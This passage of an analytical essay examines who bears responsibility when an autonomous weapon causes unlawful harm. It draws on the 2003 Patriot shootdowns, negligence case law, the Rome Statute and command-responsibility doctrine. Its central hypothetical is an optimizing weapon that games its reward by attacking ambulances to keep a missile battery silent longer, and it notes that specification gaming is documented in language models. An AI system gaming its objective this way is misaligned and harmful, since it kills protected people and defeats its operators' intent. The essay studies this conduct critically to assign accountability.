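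Work's argument counts against making recall compulsory more than against the other settings. He rejects a general rule that a person must always be able to stop the weapon. His example is a bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions, each of which picks an armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. He adds that such a rule could push commanders towards unguided weapons that harm more civilians. But he accepts limits of space and time, and notes that the US military has used autonomous weapons only in rigidly prescribed situations.

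Limits on targets also leave an optimizer much to decide, such as its route, its timing and the order in which it attacks the launchers. If simulations show that destroying the road would keep the launchers silent for several more hours, lawyers can examine that plan, and the commander can add the road to the permitted targets for this operation. The army gets new methods more slowly this way and loses any that the weapon could have found only during the mission, but a person considers each new kind of target before the weapon attacks it.

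### The envelope as a decision

Suppose the commander allows four attacks on launchers within 10 square kilometres, with a cut-off 20 minutes after the first shot. She and her legal adviser could go through the main dangers in a short meeting. The weapon might mistake a lorry for a launcher, or fire at a launcher while villagers are next to it. They could look at the map, ask who uses the roads at that hour and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If either danger occurs, she could explain what she knew and why she went ahead.

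She could not do this for a weapon that may attack any vehicle within 100 square kilometres for 12 hours. There would be too many possible outcomes to discuss, and some would depend on plans nobody had thought of. If the weapon then attacks ambulances, she may truthfully say that she did not expect it, and how much she should have foreseen is a separate question. But she chose an envelope too wide for her to consider what might happen inside it, and her superiors or a court can ask why a narrower one would not have been enough. Work similarly argues, from a military perspective, that people must take responsibility for significant uncertainty about the outcome of an attack plan.

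It would be unfair to hold her to this if she had no real choice. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* says that users need to understand both the weapon and the environment where they use it. An officer who doesn't know that the weapon attacks ambulances when it can has no particular reason to end the mission before they arrive. Her superiors may also have made much of the decision for her, by ordering 12 hours of silence when they knew that only a wide envelope could achieve it.

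## Investigating a strike: fault in the machine or fault in the objective

When a weapon hits an ambulance, an investigator has to establish why before anyone can say what the commander should have foreseen. The wreckage can look the same whether a fin jammed, the system mislabeled the ambulance, or the objective was badly written.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

The table lists the main causes. A replay runs the weapon's software again in a simulator that recreates the recorded conditions.

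| Cause | What the logs would show | What a replay would show | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component failed | A fault code, or a movement that did not match the command | Usually a normal mission, if the parts are sound | Replacing the part |
| The system misread its surroundings | An ambulance labelled as a launcher | The same mistake, given the same sensor data | Giving it the correct label |
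| The target criteria were wrong | Accurate readings that matched the target profile | The same match | Narrowing the profile |
| The system gamed its objective | An ambulance labelled as an ambulance, then a strike | The same strike | Changing the reward and retraining |
| A person misused it | Settings or a location outside the approved limits | The same strike, but only with those settings | Staying within the limits |

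A random fault is unlikely to recur when the same conditions are repeated, but gaming of the objective and software errors both do. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a patch, but they did not expect anyone to leave the computer on that long. An investigator who replayed the attack on a freshly started computer would have found nothing wrong. When a strike does not recur in a replay, the simulator may have left out the condition that caused it.

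Changing the reward is a more specific test for gaming. If a system plans during the mission, investigators can change its reward and run it again. The ambulance weapon learned its plan in advance, so they would have to retrain it, preferably several times because training involves chance. If nine of ten versions trained on silent hours attacked ambulances, and none of ten versions trained with such attacks ruled out did so, that would be strong evidence that the objective was the cause. The change also has to be large enough to stop the unlawful plan from scoring highest. A penalty of only 3 points would not do this, and investigators might wrongly conclude that the objective was not at fault.

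For these tests, investigators need the sensor data, the label the weapon gave each object, the operator's settings, the software version and the objective with its numbers. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. But even a complete log may contain no reason for the attack. It would show that the weapon recognised an ambulance and fired, and investigators would have to work out from the retrained versions that it fired because this led to a longer silence.

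### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot classified objects by programmed criteria rather than optimizing an objective, and in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the Patriot system mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot identified these missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to its friend-or-foe signal. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover many missile models from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Patriot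 crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

| Source of the problem | What the British inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Much too loose for the known threat from Iraq |
| Settings | The battery lacked the unencrypted friend-or-foe codes that all coalition aircraft used |
| Component | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about |
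| Training | Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms |
| Crew | They followed the rules of engagement, though the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited |
| Orders and support | The rules of engagement were too weak, the flight procedures did not allow for the Patriots' positions, and the battery's communications equipment had not arrived |

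The inquiry did not say how much each factor contributed. A working transponder alone would have prevented the attack, but that does not excuse the loose criteria. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Someone who read only the American statement would blame the British aircraft's transponder and not learn about the loose criteria in the American computer.

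The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot shot down on 2 April. Hawley (2017), who had long experience with the system as an Army psychologist, gives his account in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before they fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The battalion-level officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only for them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile, searching for a target that did not exist, hit the F/A-18.

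Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs in saying that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Two batteries had reported the same missile, which increased confidence that it was real. But those reports may have had a common cause. Postol suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking one aircraft can create a false missile track between them. If that happened here, the second report added much less evidence than the crews thought.

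An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered a reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, looked at both shootdowns and a third incident, in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which the enemy fired nine missiles and allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low error rate could lead the system to misidentify one. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the friend-or-foe identification system, which had already performed badly in exercises. It also warned that there was often too little data to establish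 exactly what had failed.

How an inquiry assigns blame depends partly on how far back it looks. *Machine Failing* traces Patriot's problems to a development process in which soldiers could comment only when it was too late to change the design. It also notes that the 153-page official report on the Vincennes shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never names the company that developed the ship's combat system.

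### Whether a weapon "did what it was told"

The phrase fits the Tornado case well, because the aircraft met the programmed criteria and the crew followed their rules. It fits the F/A-18 case only in part, because nobody had designed the system to report a missile that wasn't there. But if Hawley's account is right, the launcher did carry out an instruction, since "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode, whatever the officer intended.

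The phrase can be used as a test to separate gaming from component failure. A weapon with a jammed fin departs from its commands, while the ambulance weapon did exactly what it was rewarded for. But a weapon can obey its program and still fail. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, observes that autonomous systems do precisely what people have programmed them to do, yet defines failure as behaviour that departs from the operator's intentions.

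The test of whether a weapon did what it was told becomes unclear once "told" covers more than the reward. The ambulance weapon served the commander's order better than the plan she had in mind, but it broke a law that she could assume applied to every order. Even mistaking an ambulance for a launcher can count as doing what it was told, if its makers trained it on images that included ambulances labelled as launchers.

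An order's limits may also be unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which breaks up before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is uncertain whether the order still covers the attacks.

Investigators can learn more by asking which instruction someone would have had to change to prevent the strike. If a fin jammed, the instructions may have been fine. In the ambulance case, the objective would have had to change. In the Tornado case, the missile criteria would have had to change, among other things. The answer also helps investigators identify who had authority over that instruction.

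The US directive's concept of an unintended engagement does not help much in telling a fault in the machine from a fault in the objective, because it covers a strike on an ambulance whether the weapon misidentified the vehicle or met its objective in a way its designers did not intend. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes, also covered collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allowed.

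The directive separately lists possible causes of failure, which in the 2012 version that UNIDIR quotes include human error, malfunctions, coding errors and unanticipated battlefield situations. Human Rights Watch notes that the 2023 version repeats the list. The list does not mention a badly chosen objective, though it allows for other causes. An investigator could therefore classify the ambulance strike as human error, which would trace responsibility to the people who wrote the objective, or as an unanticipated situation, which might leave nobody responsible.

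### Manufacturing defects and design defects

American product-liability law similarly distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, such as a car with a cracked brake line, even if the maker took every possible care. It has a design defect if it matches its design but a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, such as a car model whose brakes are too small for its weight. Courts often shield military contractors from product-liability suits, but investigators can still use the distinction.

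The jammed fin would normally be a manufacturing defect, unless the design made jamming likely. The ambulance weapon's fault is closer to a design defect, because every copy has it and the makers had the reasonable alternative of ruling out attacks on ambulances.

No engineer chose the attack on the ambulances the way one chose the size of the brakes, which weakens the comparison. Calling the fault a design defect also does not settle whether anyone is to blame, because a court would still have to decide whether the risk was foreseeable.

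### Where each cause directs the blame

Investigators should look at the manufacturer or the maintenance crew if the weapon malfunctioned, at those who trained and tested the classifier if it misidentified the target, and at whoever approved the target criteria if those were wrong. Misuse points towards the operator, though a confusing control can shift much of the blame to its designers, as the "ready" order suggests. If the weapon gamed its objective, investigators should look at the people who set and approved that objective.

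The people responsible for the objective may have a good defence. Suppose the engineers consulted air-defence officers, a lawyer read the objective, and the weapon attacked no ambulances in tests. Nobody involved imagined that killing medics would keep replacement crews away. Negligence means falling short of reasonable care, and failing to guess one plan out of millions is not obviously negligent.

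But they needed only to know that optimizers game their objectives, and to search for unlawful ways of scoring well, without guessing the plan itself. In their sequel to a 2020 collection, Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Investigators should ask whether anyone searched for unlawful plans and what happened to the results.

The Patriot case shows that a warning can be useful without predicting a specific accident. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence. After the shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. According to *Machine Failing*, the Army also had more specific warnings from operational tests, which had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem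 or covered it in the crews' training.

Even with a duty to search, there are cases where no one can be held responsible. If competent people search thoroughly and miss the plan, they have not been negligent, and the defence succeeds. There is also no agreed standard for how much searching is enough. Even where warnings existed, as with Patriot, inquiries can end without anyone being punished.

### Two strikes on an ambulance

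In the original ambulance case, the logs show working parts, permitted settings and a vehicle correctly labelled as an ambulance. The weapon attacks again in a replay. Versions retrained on silent hours learn the same plan, while versions trained with attacks on ambulances ruled out do not. The investigators can conclude that the weapon gamed its objective, and turn to the people who wrote and approved that objective.

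Now suppose the weapon labelled the ambulance as a launcher because smoke hid its markings. The investigators replay the sensor data, reproduce the mistake, and then correct the label. If the makers restricted the weapon to launchers, it holds fire this time, so the misreading was a cause of the strike. The investigators would ask how the makers tested the classifier in smoke, who decided how certain it had to be before the weapon fired, and whether the commander knew its limits.

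If the weapon has the original objective and no restriction against attacking ambulances, it attacks them whether or not it labels them correctly. An investigator who stopped after finding the misreading would have engineers improve the classifier and return the weapon to service, where it would recognise more ambulances and still attack them.

Even if a weapon was restricted to launchers, the investigators should find out why it fired in smoke. It may have had no chance to fire in clear air, or it may have learned to wait for smoke, as a weapon can when its target filter is imperfect. They can test this by retraining it with attacks on all actual ambulances ruled out, including those it mislabels. If the new version no longer waits for smoke, the old one probably waited because smoke made its classifier mistake ambulances for launchers, which allowed it to attack them. In that case, the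 objective was at fault as well as the classifier.

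## Judging the deployer: how much must have been foreseeable

Once investigators have traced the ambulance strike to the weapon's objective, they still have to judge the commander who activated the weapon. She did not write the objective or foresee an attack on ambulances, but she may have known that optimizers sometimes reach their goals by methods nobody intended. Whether that knowledge is enough to blame her depends on whether she had to be able to foresee this particular attack or only an attack of this type.

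### How negligence law describes the harm

Judges have faced the same question in cases about ordinary accidents. Under negligence law, careless people have to pay only for the types of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. This law concerns compensation rather than punishment, and courts rarely let anyone sue over decisions made in combat. Still, the cases show that the outcome depends heavily on how a court describes the harm.

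The rule comes from a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour in 1951. Engineers on the tanker Wagon Mound carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Hot metal ignited floating cotton waste, which set fire to the oil, and the wharf burned. In 1961 the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, decided that the ship's charterers did not have to pay for the fire damage. They could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but the trial judge had found that they could not reasonably have known it would burn on water.

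Two years later the House of Lords decided Hughes v Lord Advocate. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin turned to vapour and exploded, severely burning the younger boy, who was eight. The Lords held the Post Office liable even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion, because anyone could foresee that a child who played with a lamp might get burned.

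In Doughty v Turner, a factory worker accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten chemicals. A minute or two later, the heat made the cover react, and the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. His employers could have foreseen a splash, but nobody knew that the cover could react in this way. The Court of Appeal refused him compensation because it considered an eruption a different type of accident from a splash.

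The boy and the factory worker, Doughty, were both burned in a way nobody expected by something everyone knew could burn people. The rule that the type of harm must be foreseeable doesn't settle how broadly to describe the type. Doughty would have won if the Court of Appeal had described it as burns from the liquid, and the boy would have lost if the Lords had described it as an explosion.

One way to choose a description of the harm is to ask which danger made the conduct careless. Leaving lamps where children can reach them is careless because children may burn themselves, and that is what happened. In Doughty, knocking a cover into the vat was careless because the hot liquid might splash someone, but that danger had passed by the time the liquid erupted. People can still disagree about Doughty, since hot liquid is dangerous however it leaves the vat. But under this test the description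 has to match a reason for taking care, so a court can't simply pick the one that produces the result it wants.

### Three descriptions of the ambulance strike

The broadest description of the ambulance strike is "some unlawful strike". The commander could foresee that, but anyone who issues a rifle can foresee the same. If that were enough to put her at fault, she would also be at fault if a jammed fin sent the missile into a school, however carefully she had acted.

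The narrowest description of what the deployer must have foreseen is the tactic itself, attacking ambulances to keep replacement crews away. If blame required her to foresee this, she would nearly always have a defence, because armies want optimizers partly for their ability to find plans that people haven't thought of. Users of more inventive weapons would therefore be harder to blame.

A strike on protected people that helps the weapon meet its objective falls between these cases. A commander can foresee such a strike if she knows that the weapon chooses its own methods, that its score counts only silent hours, and that medics or other protected people will be within reach. She doesn't have to work out how harming them would lengthen the silence.

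This middle description matches both the danger that makes it careless to activate such a weapon without limits and the precautions available to the deployer. The deployer could restrict the weapon to launchers, or ask whether the tests had included medics and what the weapon did to them. Those steps would work whether the weapon had learned to attack ambulances or to destroy a field hospital's generator.

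The description does not cover every attack on an ambulance. Suppose her only mistake was to send the weapon into smoke, where she knew it might confuse ambulances with launchers. If it then attacked an ambulance it had correctly identified, the victims are the ones she should have worried about, but the danger is different, as it was in Doughty. If the makers had assured her that the weapon could attack only launchers, she had no particular reason to expect it to attack something it had identified as anything else.

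Her defence is harder to assess if she received only the certificate, which did not mention that the trials had left out medics. A reasonable commander might have asked what the trials had left out, but the people who removed that information from the certificate are more clearly at fault than she is.

### What a war crime requires

Criminal liability requires more than negligence. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person normally has to act with intent and knowledge. They must mean to cause the consequence or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The legal scholars Massingham and McKenzie explain that such awareness means knowing the consequence is "virtually certain". They add that the Statute does not punish recklessness, knowingly taking an unreasonable risk.

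The commander in the ambulance case did not mean to attack ambulances, and a general warning about optimizers would not have made her virtually certain that the weapon would attack them. Even knowing the rate of unlawful attacks may not amount to that certainty. If the weapon attacks ambulances in 1% of missions, an officer who orders one mission can expect it to be lawful. But a general who approves 500 such missions faces a 99.3% chance of at least one unlawful attack. A court would have to decide whether to judge the general's approval as one decision or each mission separately.

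The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia left more room for convictions. When it tried General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo, it held that "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I includes recklessness but not mere negligence. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute defines a separate crime for attacks that fail to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. The tribunal, and later the ICC, dealt with such attacks under the crime of attacking civilians.

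That solution fits the ambulance case badly. The weapon distinguished launchers from ambulances, so if anything was indiscriminate, it was the decision to release a weapon that might attack either. Military medics are also not civilians, and the ICC's separate crime of attacking medical transports again requires intent.

Even if recklessness were enough for guilt, a commander who knows only that optimizers can misbehave might not be guilty. In Bo's example of recklessness, an operator realises that civilians are mixed in with military targets, dismisses the risk and carries on. The commander has no such specific danger in mind. Bo's earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), looked at semi-autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting. It favoured convicting people who knowingly accept a risk of killing civilians, but found that even this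 lower standard would not be met in most scenarios, partly because working with such systems changes what their users can know.

Carelessness alone does not make someone a war criminal, except under special rules for superiors. Heller notes that a soldier's honest mistake about a target is not a war crime, even if it was grossly negligent. Failing to take precautions breaches humanitarian law but is not a war crime, according to *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). At most, prosecutors could use the failure as evidence that a commander intended to hit civilians.

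The table applies these standards to the ambulance case. Courts have not settled how to treat such a weapon, so the answers are estimates.

| What the commander knew | Negligent? | Reckless? | Intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any weapon can fail | No | No | No |
| Optimizers can game their objectives, and this one's counts only silent hours | Probably, if she set no limits | Doubtful | No |
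| The weapon attacked ambulances in some tests | Yes | Probably | Only if an attack was virtually certain this time |
| It attacks ambulances whenever they arrive, and they will arrive | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The deployer's position changes if she sees the first ambulance burn and can still recall the weapon. She now knows what it is doing, but the law is less clear about whether failing to stop an attack counts as launching one. Bo explains that most national legal systems can treat a failure to act as an act if the person had a duty to act. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute removed a general provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what follows from that. In any case, she can be liable for failing to stop the weapon only if she could have stopped it in time.

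Heller compares autonomous weapons' errors to accidents as well as to soldiers' mistakes. If wind carries a bomb aimed at a military base into a village, the bombardier has not committed a crime, so a gap in criminal responsibility already exists. The comparison is less convincing for a weapon that optimizes an objective, because its makers could have changed that objective.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the existing accountability gap is no reason to accept a new one. Human and machine errors increasingly cause each other, so it makes little sense to count them separately and compare the totals. Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon and expects future cases to depend on how far users could foresee and understand the risks.

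Legislators could also create a lesser crime, such as the offence of negligent deployment that Vuletić (2025) proposes in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*. It would apply to those who design, deploy or control fully AI-driven weapons if their negligence causes unlawful harm or creates a substantial risk of it. This could cover the ambulance case, but a court would still have to choose among the three descriptions to decide what the accused should have foreseen.

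### The weapon as a tool

Several philosophers argue that some person is always morally responsible, whatever a criminal court could prove. Michael Robillard argues in a 2018 article that there is no gap in responsibility, because the weapon is itself the responsible agent if it makes real decisions, and otherwise its "decisions" are really those of the people who programmed and used it. Heller also attributes the decisions to those people, and quotes a description of such a weapon as an instrument of its developers' and users' will, even when nobody could have foreseen its behaviour.

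The tool argument is a good reason not to blame the ambulance weapon, but it is less clear that the weapon's makers decided to attack ambulances. They decided to reward silence and left the method open, and someone can choose a rule without choosing everything that follows from it. An employer who pays drivers by the delivery has not decided that they should speed, though the employer may be at fault for ignoring the possibility. The tool argument shows that any fault must lie with people, but not whether anyone was at fault, or who.

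Heller accepts both that the weapon is an instrument and that its unexpected acts can leave nobody criminally responsible. These views are consistent because people can use an instrument without knowing what it will do.

### Control over the decision to deploy

Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that people who claim there is a responsibility gap wrongly assume that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. A commander can have that control without controlling each of the weapon's choices. For example, she can prevent the ambulance weapon from attacking anyone by keeping it in its container.

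Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, develops a similar idea with a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and build a car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this, since they were only carrying out a program that allowed them to adapt, and they could do nothing until someone started them. By the same reasoning, a commander could choose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors in pursuing its goal.

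But a person can control whether the weapon starts without knowing what it will do. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for the altered car, and says that the argument narrows the responsibility gap without necessarily closing it. In the ambulance case, the commander could have prevented the strike by not activating the weapon, but the mechanic could also have prevented it by not fuelling the weapon. The commander differs from the mechanic because she was supposed to consider the risks before activating it, so the argument from control needs some account of what she should have known.

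It also matters that the attack served the weapon's goal. A commander who expects only errors may prepare for missed launchers and misidentified lorries but never consider that the weapon might attack an unplanned target because doing so helps achieve its objective.

### A fair distribution of risk

Simpson and Müller compare weapons to bridges. An engineer has to build a bridge to a required level of reliability, an official has to check it, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to make it strong enough to survive such a flood. Similarly, they argue, a weapon might be permissible even if it wrongly killed one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

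They require that the weapon put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. The ambulance weapon fails the second condition, since its makers could have trained it not to attack ambulances.

The weapon could also pass the first condition unfairly. Suppose human forces would wrongly kill 40 villagers and 2 medics in a campaign, while the weapon kills 15 villagers and 12 medics. Total deaths fall from 42 to 27, but the medics are six times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller accept that precautions must aim to protect each person affected, and they object to policies that protect most people by putting a few at greater risk. An optimizer tends to create this pattern if killing a small group helps it reach its goal, so anyone applying their test has to check the risk to each protected group as well as the total.

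On their account, the commander is not necessarily to blame, because she used the weapon within its approved settings. Engineers answer for failing to build the weapon to the required standard, public authorities for failing to regulate it, and commanders for using it outside those settings.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose that people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon should knowingly accept responsibility beforehand for its effects, including those nobody can predict. They call this a moral gambit. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind*, explains that they would require safeguards, such as audits and a process for putting mistakes right, and would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. Their proposal therefore rules out the gambit for the ambulance weapon.

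Chomanski doubts that armies would enforce such promises. He imagines an officer called Jay who accepts responsibility for a weapon that then does serious, unpredictable damage. Jay's responsibility would mean little unless he faced some consequence, even if only to his career. But Chomanski points to the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, for which the Pentagon punished nobody, and to a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan. The report found that US military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts, and that commanders decided whether a case went to trial. Some of those commanders had reason to fear questions about their own conduct.

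Accepting blame in advance also cannot put someone at fault. People can promise to pay for whatever happens, as insurers do, but if a commander took every reasonable precaution, an unforeseeable attack is not her fault, even if she signed a statement accepting blame. Requiring a signature could still be useful, because it gives the officer a reason to ask what the weapon's score leaves out.

A recent mathematical result gives a reason to doubt that these arguments can always account for all the responsibility for an outcome. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) sets four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals. Those who bear it must have helped cause the outcome. Nobody's share may exceed what they could have predicted. For every type of outcome, someone must have a substantial share, and the shares must add up to the whole. The paper proves that no division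 can meet all four conditions once machines that interact with people in a feedback loop exceed a certain level of autonomy.

Roughly, if three people could have predicted enough to bear 30%, 20% and 10% of the responsibility, nobody bears the other 40%. A supporter of the no-gap argument can reply that responsibility need not add up to a fixed total. The theorem may not apply to the ambulance weapon, which receives no human input after activation. How much a person could have predicted again depends on whether they had to predict the type of attack or its details.

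### Whether "something may go wrong" is enough

Leveringhaus, Himmelreich and Calderonio all rely on the commander's choice to take a risk. Critics can object that everyone who uses any weapon knows it may go wrong. If that knowledge is enough for blame, a commander who fires an ordinary shell is as blameworthy as one who releases an untested optimizer over a town. If it isn't, knowing that an autonomous weapon is unpredictable can't be enough either.

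The objection succeeds if the harm is described only as "something may go wrong", but specification gaming is more specific than that. Researchers have documented it in games, robots, a fusion reactor and language models. They know it is likely when a score omits something important and the system is free to search for ways to raise that score. A commander can check for both conditions before a mission and choose precautions against this particular danger.

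A second lawsuit over the Sydney Harbour fire shows how such knowledge changes what people must do. The owners of two damaged ships sued, and their evidence about what a ship's engineer should know differed from the evidence in the first case. In 1966 the Privy Council found that a properly qualified engineer would have recognised a slight risk that the oil could catch fire. Because stopping the spill would have cost nothing, the charterers were not justified in ignoring even a slight risk, and they were liable.

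By 2026, a competent maker of optimizing weapons has no excuse for not knowing about specification gaming. What a commander should have foreseen depends on what her army taught her. If officers learn about gaming in training and her manual explains the weapon's objective, she should have asked about the medics. If nobody told her that the weapon worked by maximizing a score, most of the fault lies with those who trained and equipped her.

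Bo warns against blaming whoever was closest to the machine. As automated systems took over more of flying, accident investigators often still blamed pilots for failures the pilots had little power to prevent. A rule that the deployer always answers for an optimizer could treat deployers the same way, and it would benefit the makers.

How much blame a commander deserves then depends on how likely this type of attack was, how much harm it would do, what she knew, and how easily she could have prevented it. The phrase "something may go wrong" leaves out these details. Suppose one commander learns that the tests left out medics, then limits the weapon to launchers and sets a cut-off before ambulances can arrive. If it still hits an ambulance, she deserves little or no blame. Another commander hears the same warning but activates the weapon without limits because she wants the full 12 hours.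 She deserves much more blame, even though neither commander foresaw the tactic.

The second commander was never entitled to the four hours of silence that a restriction would have denied her, because the weapon could gain them only by killing medics. If she argues against a restriction, she can count only the lawful advantages she would have given up, such as the chance to destroy the road to the battery.

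### What she may owe without being at fault

Someone can owe compensation without being at fault, and so without being to blame. Simpson and Müller describe a company that sells a malaria drug known to cause hallucinations in a few patients. If the drug is valuable overall and as safe as morality requires, nobody is to blame for those cases, but the company may still owe the patients compensation because it sold the drug knowing the risk. The medics' families could have a claim of this kind even if everyone had acted carefully, though it would make little sense to expect an officer to pay it from her salary.

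The commander also owes an explanation, whether or not she could have foreseen the attack, because she chose the weapon, the place and the time. She can say what she learned from the certificate, which questions she asked, and why she thought a wider area or a longer mission was necessary. Her answers may clear her by showing that someone withheld the test results, or they may reveal that she saw the warning and ignored it.

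In *I Plead Ignorance*, Kwik (2026) models how a user's state of mind changes after a weapon's first incident of civilian harm. If the user investigates, she may learn that the weapon is dangerous and then risk criminal liability for using it again. She can remain ignorant by not investigating, because modern AI is hard to predict and one incident may not reveal its cause. Kwik concludes that the law gives users a reason to neglect their duty to monitor their weapons.

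An officer who has received a report that the weapon burned ambulances has a specific reason to ask whether it will do so again, unlike an officer who has never heard of specification gaming. Her army could treat failure to ask as misconduct, whatever the inquiry would have found, so she could not protect herself by leaving the report unread.

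## Comparing the deployer with a commander whose subordinates went too far

Military law already deals with officers whose soldiers commit crimes while carrying out a loosely worded order. The commander in the ambulance case resembles such an officer because she said what she wanted and left the method open. If the comparison holds, a court could judge her by rules developed since 1945.

### Orders that leave the method open

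In a mission-type order, as the US Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) describes it, the commander sets the goal and explains the reason for it, and the subordinate chooses the method. The publication traces the idea to Helmuth von Moltke, a 19th-century Prussian general who thought war had become too confused for commanders to direct in detail. General George Kenney worked this way in the Southwest Pacific during the Second World War, where distances were long and communications poor. He gave his air task forces their units, missions and areas, and left the detailed planning to their commanders.

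Like a subordinate, an optimizer receives a goal, finds its own method and may act where nobody can reach it. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), British doctrine from 2017 described an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent". The doctrine added that an autonomous aircraft's overall activity would be predictable, though its individual actions might not be.

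The ambulance weapon, however, is given the "what", as a count of silent hours, without the "why". Suppose the commander wants the battery silent so that transport aircraft can land nearby. If the last aircraft leaves after six hours, soldiers who know the reason can stop. The weapon still earns a point for each further hour of silence, so it would attack ambulances to keep the battery silent after the aircraft have gone.

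A proper mission-type order also limits how subordinates may achieve the objective, and officers give it to people they have reason to trust. *Understanding mission command* (Sharpe and Creviston, 2015) calls trust the guiding principle of the approach. The ambulance weapon was given an objective with no limits on how to achieve it, and the only reason to trust the weapon was its test record.

### When commanders answer for their troops

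Commanders are guilty of crimes they order. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia extended this to officers who give an order while aware of a substantial likelihood that carrying it out will involve a crime.

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they never ordered, under the doctrine of command (or superior) responsibility. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make their commanders prevent breaches by people under their control and, where necessary, suppress and report them. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or repress it.

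Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is guilty of a crime committed by forces under her effective control if three conditions hold. She knew or should have known of the crime, she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent it, repress it or refer it to investigators, and the crime resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

Courts have disagreed about how much this duty demands. General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces that massacred civilians and prisoners in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. An American military commission tried him for failing to control them and sentenced him to death on 7 December 1945, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*. The US Supreme Court held that an army commander must take appropriate measures within his power to prevent such acts.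 It left the officers on the commission to decide whether Yamashita had done enough. Justice Frank Murphy argued in dissent that nobody had charged Yamashita with ordering the crimes or even knowing of them, and that American attacks had destroyed the communications he needed to control his troops. The Americans executed him in February 1946.

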